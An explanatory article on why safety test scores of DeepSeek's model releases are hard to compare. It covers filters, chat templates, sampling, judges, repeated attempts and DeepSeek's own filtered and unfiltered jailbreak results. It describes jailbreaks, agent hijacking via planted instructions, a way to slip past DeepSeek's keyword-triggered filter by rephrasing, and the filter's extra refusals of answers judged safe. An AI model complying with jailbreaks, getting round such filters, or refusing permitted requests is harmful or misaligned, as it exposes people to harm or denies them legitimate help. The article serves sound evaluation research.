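# Comparing safety test results across DeepSeek model versions

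## DeepSeek's releases and what a safety test measures

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, programs that generate text in reply to a prompt. Since December 2024 it has released a new or revised model every few months, and anyone can download nearly all of them. University groups, security firms and government institutes test these models for safety. In a common test, they send a model requests for harmful material, such as instructions for making a weapon, and count how often it complies. Readers then compare the scores of older and newer versions to judge whether DeepSeek's models are becoming safer. This comparison can mislead because a score depends on many things besides the model.

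Safety tests of R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, can give different results depending on whether they include DeepSeek's external filter. Suppose a researcher downloads R1, runs it on her own computers and sends it harmful requests, each wrapped in a jailbreak (a prompt that tries to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse). R1 complies with many of them, and she reports that it is very unsafe. A colleague sends the same requests to R1 on DeepSeek's official service, where the filter, called the "risk control system", flags dialogues and can retract an answer. He sees far fewer harmful answers and reports that the same model is fairly safe. DeepSeek's own tests with and without the filter show a gap of this kind.

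The first researcher downloaded the model's weights, also called parameters, the numbers DeepSeek set during training that determine how the model responds to a prompt. R1 has open weights, so anyone can run it without DeepSeek's service. Her colleague used a hosted service, in which a company runs the model on its own machines and offers it through an app or an API (an interface for other programs). DeepSeek hosts its own models, and other companies host them too, with whatever filters and settings they choose.

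### The releases since V3

The dates in the table come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), which records changes to its API. Some of the models write out long reasoning, which DeepSeek calls thinking, before they reply, while others reply immediately. Since V3.1, a single model has been able to do either, depending on the mode the user selects.

| Release | Date | Reasons before answering? | Offers both modes? | Weights published? |
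|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | No | No | Yes |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | In thinking mode | Yes | Yes |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | In thinking mode | Yes | Yes |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | In thinking mode | Yes | Yes |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | In thinking mode | Yes | Yes |
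| V4-Pro and V4-Flash, preview | 24 April 2026 | In thinking mode | Yes | Yes |
| V4-Flash-0731 | 31 July 2026 | In thinking mode | Yes | Yes |
| V4-Pro, general release | 13 August 2026 | In thinking mode | Yes | Yes |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | In thinking mode | Yes | Yes |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | In thinking mode | Yes | Not mentioned in the change log |

For most rows, the entry in the last column comes from DeepSeek's own announcements. DeepSeek published V3 together with a paper, and DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT License, which allows almost any use. DeepSeek (2025) posted the weights of R1-0528 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. NVIDIA (2025), which hosts V3.1-Terminus, links to a copy there. DeepSeek (2026) did not mention weights when it announced the general release of V4-Pro, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in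 *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, soon found them on Hugging Face, in files totaling 893 GB.

Until August 2025, DeepSeek had separate lines of V models, which replied at once, and R models, which reasoned first. The "DeepThink" button in the app switched between them, and DeepSeek (2025) advised users to turn it off, and so use V3, for tasks that didn't need complex reasoning. DeepSeek explained at the launch of V3.1 that the button now switched between two modes of one model. A comparison of V3 with R1 therefore involves models that differ both in their training and in whether they reason before replying. With V3.1 or a later release, a tester can turn reasoning on and off without changing the weights.

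The four digits at the end of some names are a date, so R1-0528 is the 28 May version of R1. Each dated revision is a separate model for the purposes of a safety test, even if the revision looks minor. V4-Flash-0731 has the same architecture and size as the April preview, and DeepSeek redid only its post-training. Post-training is the late stage in which a developer teaches a model how to behave, including which requests to refuse, so refusals can change while everything else about the model looks the same. Readers could not detect such a change from the change log, because DeepSeek lists scores for mathematics, coding or agent work (tasks in which a model takes a series of actions, such as running programs) with most releases but gives no refusal rate for any of them.

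A version number can also cover more than one model. DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4 as two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. As of mid-November 2026, the company had listed only a Flash model for V4.1, which has 552 billion parameters and a new architecture according to DeepSeek (2026). Anyone who compares V4 with V4.1 therefore has to specify which V4 model they mean. V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash differ in product line as well as version.

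The API name in a tester's code does not reliably identify the model tested. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for its non-reasoning model. Between December 2024 and July 2026, when DeepSeek planned to withdraw the name, it referred in turn to V3, V3-0324, V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp, V3.2 and V4-Flash. The newer name deepseek-v4-flash has referred to the April preview, then the July revision, then V4.1-Flash. The app and the API also do not always change together. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash on the API but left the app and the website on their existing models.

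Even DeepSeek's own announcements can mislead testers about which model is answering their requests. In September 2026 the company said that it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from the 14th. According to its change log, it then kept V4-Pro running because users wanted it. A tester who relied on the first statement would attribute V4-Pro's results to V4.1-Flash. A usable safety report gives the test date and the point of access, not just the API name.

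Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller "distilled" models that have R1 in their names but are different models. DeepSeek made them by taking existing models from Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series and training them further on reasoning text that R1 had generated, according to R1's model card (the documentation page that comes with the weights). The largest has 70 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1. DeepSeek made another with R1-0528, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that this model runs on a single graphics processor, which makes distilled models attractive to testers without a large cluster. But a distilled model starts from another company's weights, with whatever safety training they had received, and DeepSeek then changes those weights by training on R1's text.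 Its safety score therefore reflects both companies' training and can't be used in place of a score for the full R1.

### What produces a score

Nine components together produce a safety score, so identifying the model leaves much unspecified. The first five belong to the system under test, and the other four to the test.

1. The weights are those of one particular release, in the sense of the table above.

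2. Precision is the number of bits that the computer uses to store each weight. Quantisation means storing the weights at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run. The original files of V3-0324 took up 641 GB. Within hours of the release a 4-bit copy of 352 GB was in circulation, as Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-0324*, noted. Rounding changes the stored numbers slightly, so the two copies can reply differently to the same prompt.

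3. The chat template is the pattern of markers that separates the parts of a conversation, and the system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, the host or the tester places before the user's message. DeepSeek (2025) changed the template with V3.1. In that model the template also selects the mode, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek-v3.1*, so a wrong template can turn a test of the thinking mode into a test of the other one. System prompts can do similar work: DeepSeek sets one of V4-Pro's reasoning modes partly through a system prompt.

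4. Sampling settings govern how the software picks each next piece of text from the probabilities that the model computes. The best known is temperature; higher values make the outputs vary more between runs. Another, top-p, restricts the choice to the likeliest candidates. For its coding-agent tests of V4-Flash, DeepSeek used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. The V4 models add a choice of thinking effort (low, high or max), which a tester should record in the same place. Willison asked V4-Pro for a drawing of a pelican at three effort levels and got three very different birds. That is one informal trial, and it had nothing to do with safety, but it gives a reason to write the setting down.

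5. A filter is a separate program that checks the user's request, the model's reply or both, and can block or withdraw text. In November 2026 DeepSeek added an optional safety check to its API. When a developer switches it on, the service reviews input and output and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. Two people can thus test the same API name on the same day, one with this check and one without.

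6. The test prompts are the harmful goals that the tester has chosen. A model may refuse nearly every request about biological weapons and comply with many about fraud, so the mix of topics moves the total.

7. The attack is the way in which the tester presents each goal. The plainest is to ask directly. Others wrap the goal in a jailbreak, or use a program that keeps rewriting the prompt until something works. Against AI agents, testers also try agent hijacking: they plant instructions in data that the agent reads, such as an email, so that it does the attacker's task instead of the user's.

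8. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful. A simple rule might look for phrases of refusal, while a stricter judge asks whether the answer would help anyone do harm. With a reasoning model the tester has to settle whether the judge reads the thinking as well, since it can contain material that the final reply leaves out.

9. The rule for combining attempts turns many verdicts into one number, usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which the test judged that the model complied. Suppose that a model complies with every goal in one of ten independent tries. If the tester makes a single try per goal, the expected ASR is 10%. If the tester makes ten tries and counts a goal as achieved when any of them succeeds, it is about 65%.

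A difference in any of these components except the weights is a potential confound, because it could explain why two tests gave different results.

### Safety of the weights and safety of the service

Which components a comparison must hold fixed depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester may reasonably ask how safe the weights are on their own, without a filter or system prompt. This matters more for DeepSeek than for a company that keeps its weights private, because anyone who downloads R1 can leave out the filter and write any system prompt, and DeepSeek cannot take the files back.

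To compare two versions on this question, the tester should change the weights and hold the other eight components fixed, with no filter on either side. The fair way to handle the template is to give each model the one its developer intended, with the same system prompt text, because each model learned its own template during training and V3's would handicap V3.1. Reasoning modes should match too, so V3 should be compared with V3.1 in non-thinking mode, and R1 with V3.1 in thinking mode. V4's effort levels have no exact match in the older models, so a careful tester would run it at more than one.

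The other question is how safe the service is, or what a user can get out of DeepSeek's app or API on a given day. A school or company deciding whether to allow the app needs to know this, and has little use for a score from unfiltered weights. This test includes the filter, system prompt and default settings, so the tester leaves them as DeepSeek has set them and holds fixed the test prompts, the attack, the judge and the combining rule. The result can change from month to month even without a new release, because DeepSeek can tighten or loosen its filter without changing the model. Such a change would make the service safer or less safe, but it would not show whether the newer weights refuse more often than the old ones.

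A test run through a third company's API does not measure DeepSeek's own service, and it may not measure the weights as DeepSeek published them. NVIDIA, for example, offers V3.1 on a free endpoint (an address to which programs send requests). The result can count as a test of the weights if the tester has established the precision at which the host runs the model and confirmed that the host adds no filter or system prompt of its own. Without that information, it is a test of the host's service.

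## When two attack success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025) argues that an attack success rate is an estimate of a probability, not a property of a model like its number of parameters. Two rates can show which model is safer only if the probabilities behind them are comparable and each test measures its own probability correctly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft presented the argument as a position paper at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. An earlier workshop paper by the group, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), was stricter and advised against comparing attack success rates across time, settings or systems in general. The 2025 paper explains when a comparison is sound, so readers can apply it to claims about DeepSeek's releases.

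### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is using these figures to estimate survival probabilities for patients beyond the trial. If the trial's researchers had measured two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the standard one, the comparison would be invalid however many patients they had enrolled.

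Red teaming, in which testers probe a system for undesirable behaviour, has the same structure. Three things define the probability that an ASR estimates:

- The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the test prompts are meant to represent.
- The conditions of attack are what the attacker knows and may do, such as which methods are available and how many attempts each goal gets. The system's own configuration, including its system prompt and temperature, has to be fixed as well.
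- The success criteria state which responses count as harmful.

Written as a formula, the attack success probability is

a = P(the response to goal g meets the success criteria), for a goal g drawn from the goal distribution.

A tester never observes *a* directly. She calculates the ASR using a list of prompts in place of the whole distribution and a judge in place of perfect knowledge of the criteria.

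Chouldechova and colleagues' first requirement is conceptual coherence, which means that it must make sense to compare the two probabilities. Comparing R1's bare weights with V3.2 behind DeepSeek's filter fails this requirement if the question is which weights are safer. The second requirement is measurement validity, which means that a test must measure the probability its author defined.

A list of prompts can fail the validity requirement if some of its "harmful" prompts are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from a large jailbreak study by Chu and co-authors, who had written them to match the prohibitions in AI companies' usage policies. One prompt in the adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model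 complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. If a new model version stops refusing the harmless prompts on such a list, its safety score gets worse.

Running the same procedure on both models does not guarantee a valid comparison either. If a developer trained the new version on the test prompts, the test measures something different in that version than in the old one. Sometimes a valid comparison even requires different procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, which requires one definition of toxicity but separate English and French tests. The same reasoning supports using each DeepSeek version's own chat template.

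### Repeated attempts

An ASR usually counts goals, not attempts, so it rises with the number of tries that the tester allows for each goal. If a model complies with a request with probability p on each independent try, it refuses K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability that it complies at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 30 tries | 100 tries |
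|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| p = 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| p = 0.20 | 20% | 89% | 99.9% | about 100% |

One report could thus give a model an ASR of 5% and another could give the same model 79%, with no mistake in either.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in tests that Huang and co-authors ran on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model. Huang's team compared GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request, with their own method, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. They reported an ASR of 31% for GCG and 89% for their method. But they generated one response per goal for GCG and 392 for their method (eight at each of 49 settings). A scoring model then picked the most promising of these. With 392 tries, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding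 at least once.

To separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra tries, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the same 100 prompts, drawing 49 responses to each prompt at every setting and adding two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0. The one-shot rate, the share of single responses that the judge counted as successes, stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate, which counts a goal as achieved if any of its 49 responses succeeds, rose with temperature. For the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, however, the one-shot rate also rose more noticeably with temperature.

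The best-of-49 rate can rise while the average stays flat because the best-of-49 rate depends on how success is spread across the prompts. Suppose ten requests have an average chance of success per try, p, of 0.05. If one has a p of 0.5 and the other nine never succeed, 30 tries per request will succeed on one request in ten. If all ten have a p of 0.05, 30 tries per request will succeed on about eight. In the Llama 2 rerun, higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to succeed on a given try, but they also gave more prompts a small chance of success, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

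R1's ASR similarly depends on the number of tries. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew five responses from R1 for each of 60 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Their judge marked 6.3% of the responses as unsafe, but 21.7% of the requests produced at least one unsafe response. On 50 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, the figures were 27.6% and 44.0%. If every request in a set had carried the same risk, the formula would have given 28% for the first set and 80% for the second. R1's unsafe responses were evidently concentrated on certain requests, especially in the second set, so the formula alone cannot convert a one-try ASR into a five-try ASR. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes the conversion by using a beta distribution to describe how p varies between prompts. Fitting that distribution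 still requires several tries per prompt, because a single try shows only the average.

Other rules for combining attempts give different rates. *The Great Pretender* (2026) analyses a rule that counts a goal only if all k attempts succeed, which has probability p^k. With p = 0.5 and five attempts, this rule gives 3%, while the at-least-one rule gives 97%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer's report on a model called Beam, uses "attack success rate" for the share of individual attempts that worked and "break rate" for the share of scenarios in which any attempt did. In areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, attempts on Beam rarely worked, yet a persistent automated search could still succeed in most scenarios. Comparing Beam's attack success rate with a best-of-30 rate for a DeepSeek model would therefore make Beam look far safer than the evidence supports.

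A high ASR can also come from repeated tries rather than a clever attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts from Chu and co-authors to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and reached a best-of-50 rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and co-authors tested had scored 0.88 on that model. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different judges, but it is a reason to check how many tries produced a high ASR before attributing it to the attack or to the model's weakness.

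### Errors by the judge

Two tests can match in their goals, attacks and attempts and still give different scores to equally safe models, because judges make mistakes. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags as harmful. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. With one try per goal,

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

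Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success probability of 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the expected ASR is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second because the judge's errors lean toward "harmless" on the first and "harmful" on the second. These figures are consistent with a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 for the second.

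A tester who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 0.5 for both systems. To learn the error rates, the tester needs people to label a sample of responses from each model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that studies report the judge's performance separately for each model, and found that jailbreak studies rarely do.

An imperfect judge can still be good enough to compare two DeepSeek versions if it has the same error rates on both. Under the formula, the expected gap between their scores is then the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Suppose the true probability falls from 50% for an old version to 30% for a new one, and the judge has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 on both. The expected scores are 50% and 38%, so the judge understates the improvement but puts the versions in the right order.

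A judge can make more errors on one model's responses than on another's. Andriushchenko and co-authors, whose work Chouldechova and colleagues cite, noticed that two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for compliance, an error that was rare with other models. They also reported that a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so which model looked safer depended on the judge.

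A larger experiment shows how much judges can disagree about the same text. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, collected responses to jailbreak prompts, 900 each from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. Eight language models then judged whether each response was a refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The table shows the share of responses that each judge classed as compliance.

| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
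|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

All eight judges scored Qwen as more compliant than Gemma. But a reader who took Qwen's score from a paper that used Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and Gemma's from a paper that used Claude Opus 5 would compare 1.0% with 19.9% and conclude that Qwen was much safer. The judges' shared ranking is also uncertain, because human annotators who read a sample of the responses put compliance at about 27% for Qwen and 28% for Gemma, and the samples were too small to show which model complied more.

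The three judges at the top of the table labeled most compliant answers as evasion. Many of the attacks asked for harmful content in the form of a story or a historical account, and these small models tended to treat that framing as a sign of evasion. A routine accuracy check can miss this problem. Most of Gemma's responses were refusals, so Llama-3.1-8B matched the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of the responses without labeling any as compliant. Bin Safi recommends that studies publish the number of responses in each class, which would show when a judge almost never uses one of them.

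Keyword judges tend to overcount successes because they count any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small models. The ASR was 96.0% with a keyword judge and 2.7% with a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

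Changing the judge also reverses the order of models in some studies but not in others. Nguyen and colleagues saw the ranking of attacks reverse, but the same model was the most vulnerable under all three judges. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight evaluators to identical outputs from two models, and in one comparison the choice of evaluator and cutoff changed which model seemed more robust. It also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that researchers often take their success criteria from an earlier dataset or judge prompt without stating them. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, found that two judges differed by about 30% in the ASR they gave a model listed as DeepSeek-7B.

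Some judges do agree closely. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled about 3,150 responses from a Llama model, and their totals for "safe" and "unsafe" differed by less than 2% of the responses. However, agreement does not guarantee that the labels are correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the labels of four specialised safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found some requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

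On average, those four judges did only slightly better than chance. This figure applies to hard cases, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. In a test that also includes thousands of plain refusals, a judge will classify most of those refusals correctly. Accuracy also depended on the model under test, which matters more for comparing versions. The judge from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, correctly classified 45% of the responses that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. DeepSeek changed the HarmBench judge for its own tests, so its scores and other groups' HarmBench scores may contain different errors.

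False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, a test that makes 49 attempts per goal and counts any flagged response as a success will report an ASR of 63% for a model that never complies. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples many responses had the highest ASR before the researchers corrected for the judge's mistakes and the lowest afterwards. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat each of 50 harmful questions 100 times, the keyword judge flagged at least one success for every question, and the language-model judge did so for half of them. A rough manual check found successes for 42% of the questions.

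### Judging reasoning models

Researchers developed most safety judges on short answers, not on long reasoning like R1's. Jiang and colleagues tested four judges on responses from six reasoning models, including two distilled R1 models but not the full R1. They started with 360 responses and dropped the 88 that their annotators could not clearly label as safe or unsafe. On the remaining 272, matching refusal phrases agreed with the human labels 70.2% of the time, OpenAI's moderation service 80.5%, the HarmBench judge 80.9% and Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, 88.2%. The judges are probably less accurate on reasoning models' responses overall, since those include unclear cases.

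Whether the judge reads the reasoning can change the score considerably. Jiang and colleagues had Llama-Guard assess the reasoning and the final answer separately, and pooled the results for R1 and its distilled models. On StrongREJECT, 36.5% of the final answers were unsafe, and in another 22.4% of cases the reasoning was unsafe but the answer was safe. A judge that reads only the answer would report about 37%, and one that counts unsafe text anywhere in the output would report about 59%. On WildJailbreak the two figures would be 43% and 51%. Both measurements are legitimate, since DeepSeek shows users the reasoning, but they estimate different probabilities. Bin Safi asked the two target models to reason before answering but gave the judges only the answers, so those results don't measure harmful content in the reasoning.

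This is a particular risk when comparing V3 with R1, or the two modes of a later model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that ASRs fall as models write longer outputs, and suggest that the judge's error rate may vary with length. If it does, the judge will err at different rates on a reasoning model and on one that replies at once, so two equally safe models can get different scores. A tester can check for this by having people label a sample of outputs from each model or mode.

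### Sample size and ceilings

A valid test can still be too small to support a conclusion. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises the analysis by Chouldechova and colleagues as purely qualitative because it does not calculate how much evidence is missing or which part of that gap more data would close. Standard statistics can partly answer these questions.

If a model complies with all 50 harmful goals in a test, the number Cisco used for R1, its attack success rate is 100%, but its true probability of complying could be lower. The exact 95% confidence interval extends down to about 93%, the probability at which 50 successes in a row would occur 2.5% of the time (0.025^(1/50)). A second model with a true probability of 98% would also score 100% about 36% of the time.

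The uncertainty is larger when the ASR is near 50%. If an old version complies with 30 of 50 goals and a new version with 24 of another 50, the ASR has fallen by 12 points, from 60% to 48%. The 95% interval for that difference runs from a fall of about 31 points to a rise of about 7. A tester needs roughly 390 goals for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points in this range.

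Using the same goals for both versions can reduce that number if the tester keeps the result for each goal. In the example, the new version complied with six fewer goals. If it refused six that the old version had answered, and answered none that the old version had refused, a split this one-sided would occur only about 3% of the time between equally safe models. If it refused 15 that the old version had answered, and answered nine that the old version had refused, the same totals would be weak evidence of any change. Most readers see only the totals, so they cannot tell these cases apart.

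Testing more goals narrows the interval around a result but doesn't correct the test's errors. With 10,000 prompts, the judge in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues would still score two equally safe systems at about 0.46 and 0.60, with a very narrow interval around each score.

Large samples also do not help when every model scores close to 100%. Suppose that, for every goal, a jailbreak succeeds on 50% of tries against an old version and 10% against a new one. A test with one try per goal would show this large improvement, but a best-of-50 test would give 100% for the old version and 99.5% for the new one. The test cannot rank the versions at this ceiling, or when every model refuses everything. Testers can avoid both problems by using goals of varied difficulty or by reporting the ASR at several numbers of attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. *Single-Configuration Attack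 Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues for reporting results across variants of an attack, because the variant with the highest ASR fails on some prompts where other variants succeed.

### What a single success proves

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming from their argument when the tester only wants to know whether a failure is possible, because one example is enough to show that it is. If an expert confirms that V3.1 has produced usable instructions for a weapon, its weights can produce them, even if it took 10,000 attempts with an unusual system prompt. The finding remains relevant after DeepSeek releases a safer model, because people who have downloaded V3.1 can keep running it.

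The confirmation matters because of the judge errors described above. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that, when an attack had sampled many responses, a single flagged response gave very little confidence that the model had complied. Refusing all 50 goals in a test doesn't prove that a model always refuses, because its true rate of compliance could still be as high as 7%. One confirmed failure each in V3 and V3.1 proves that both can fail, but not which fails more often.

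## DeepSeek's own tests with and without its service filters

DeepSeek tested V3 and R1 on harmful questions with and without its service filter, using the same weights in each comparison. In the most extreme case, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts without the filter and 4.3% with it.

The results come from a safety report in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues. The paper explains how DeepSeek trained the model and was published in *Nature* in September 2025. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), no other major AI company had published peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its own models. Peer reviewers assess a paper's methods but rarely repeat its experiments, so the figures rest on DeepSeek's own testing.

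### How the risk control system works

The risk control system runs after each round of a conversation, in three steps:

1. Software compares the user's query with a list of keywords that often come up in safety and ethics cases. If it finds a match, it flags the dialogue.
2. The software inserts the flagged query and the model's response into a fixed review prompt and sends it to V3. The prompt asks V3 to analyse the response and then list the numbers of any safety standards that it violates, or −1 if it violates none.
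3. The system uses V3's verdict to decide whether to retract the dialogue.

The review prompt gives V3 eleven standards. The first states that users may try jailbreaks or role-play and that a disclaimer does not excuse unsafe content. Others cover familiar harms such as weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm and false medical advice. Some go further than most safety tests. A response can fail for breaking local policies, predicting a stock market crash within six months, explaining how to get around network restrictions or promising a service upgrade that the assistant can't deliver. The filter may therefore retract answers that an outside judge would consider harmless.

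V3 reviews a dialogue only if the user's query contains a word on the keyword list, so a harmful response to any other query reaches the user without review. The system acts only after the model has responded, and Guo and colleagues do not say whether a user can read an answer before the system retracts it.

### Results on plain questions and jailbreaks

For their in-house test, Guo and colleagues wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, making 1,120 in total. The topics fall into four groups: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethics. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled responses "unsafe" if they failed to meet safety standards and "safe" if they addressed the question while pointing out the risks. A bare refusal, from either the model or the filter, counted as a "rejection". GPT-4o's labels matched those of human reviewers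 on more than 95% of a sample.

The team also collected 2,232 jailbreak templates, combined them at random with the in-house questions and applied the same three labels to the responses. In the table, the share of safe responses is 100% minus the shares for the other two labels.

| Test and model | Filter | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, V3 | Off | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% |
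| Plain questions, V3 | On | 5.3% | 25.4% | 69.3% |
| Plain questions, R1 | Off | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Plain questions, R1 | On | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| Jailbreaks, V3 | Off | 36.4% | 8.9% | 54.7% |
| Jailbreaks, V3 | On | 2.3% | 46.5% | 51.2% |
| Jailbreaks, R1 | Off | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| Jailbreaks, R1 | On | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

The filter lowered R1's unsafe rate by 16.7 points, a difference too large to be due to chance. If the 1,120 questions were independent, the 95% margin of error on R1's 25.2% would be about 2.5 points. The real margin is probably somewhat wider because each question appears in two languages.

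The filter reduces unsafe answers more on some topics than others. For R1, it cut unsafe answers about illegal behaviour from 28.9% to 6.6%. Unsafe answers about harmful behaviour, which includes self-harm and privacy violations, fell less, from 32.5% to 13.0%.

The filter also removed a larger share of unsafe answers on jailbreak prompts than on plain questions. About a third of R1's unsafe answers got past it on plain questions, compared with about a twentieth on jailbreak prompts. With the filter on, both models had lower unsafe rates on jailbreak prompts than on plain questions. This is probably because the team added jailbreak templates to existing questions. Any listed keyword in the question would still be in the query, and the template might contain more, so the software would flag more dialogues for V3 to review.

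If this explanation is right, the 4.3% figure is weak evidence of how often attackers who adapt to the filter would succeed. They could rephrase a question to avoid the listed words and escape V3's review altogether, a strategy that random combinations of templates and questions don't test.

Guo and colleagues also revised the judge prompt for the jailbreak test to focus on the manipulation in jailbreak attempts, so the rise in R1's unsafe rate from 25.2% to 85.9% combines the effect of the jailbreaks with any effect of the new prompt. They do not report how often the judge agreed with people after this change. The comparison between 85.9% and 4.3% is more reliable because both figures come from tests with the revised prompt.

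### Comparing a filtered result with an unfiltered one

A group that tests R1 on DeepSeek's service could report an unsafe rate 81.6 percentage points lower than a group that runs the same jailbreaks on the identical downloaded weights. If the second group mislabelled its model as a newer release, readers would conclude that the newer version was much less safe.

A mismatch in filter use can also reverse the order of two models. With the filter off for both, R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks was 49.5 points higher than V3's. But R1 appears much safer if its rate with the filter, 4.3%, is compared with V3's rate without it, 36.4%. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a paper by outside researchers, also reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3.

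Testing both models with the filter would make the comparison fair for someone choosing between the two services, but it would hide most of the difference between the weights. The gap shrinks from 49.5 points to 2.0 with the filter. DeepSeek could release weights that are much safer or much less safe than the previous version, and a test of its service might barely show the change.

DeepSeek's comparisons with other companies' models have the same problem. Guo and colleagues note that their results for those models include any external filters the developers use. They still conclude that R1 without its filter is moderately safe, comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The two models have similar unsafe rates on plain questions, 25.2% for R1 and 22.0% for GPT-4o. Under jailbreaks the rates are 85.9% and 30.4%, so the conclusion does not hold for that test, though some of the difference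 may come from OpenAI's filters rather than GPT-4o's weights.

### The cost in rejections

The filter makes the service safer mostly by rejecting more requests. Under jailbreaks, R1's rejection rate rose from 1.9% without the filter to 87.3% with it. Nearly all of the added rejections replaced unsafe answers, since the share of safe answers fell by only 3.8 points.

The filter was less selective on plain questions. With it, R1's rejections rose by 21.7 points, its unsafe answers fell by 16.7 points, and its safe answers fell by 5.0 points. On balance, almost a quarter of the extra rejections replaced answers that the judge would have called safe. V3's safe answers also fell by 5.0 points.

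All the in-house questions concern sensitive topics, so these figures do not show how often the filter blocks ordinary requests. The XSTest benchmark partly addresses this by including legitimate questions that an overcautious model might refuse, but DeepSeek took its XSTest scores from an outside platform that probably did not use the filter.

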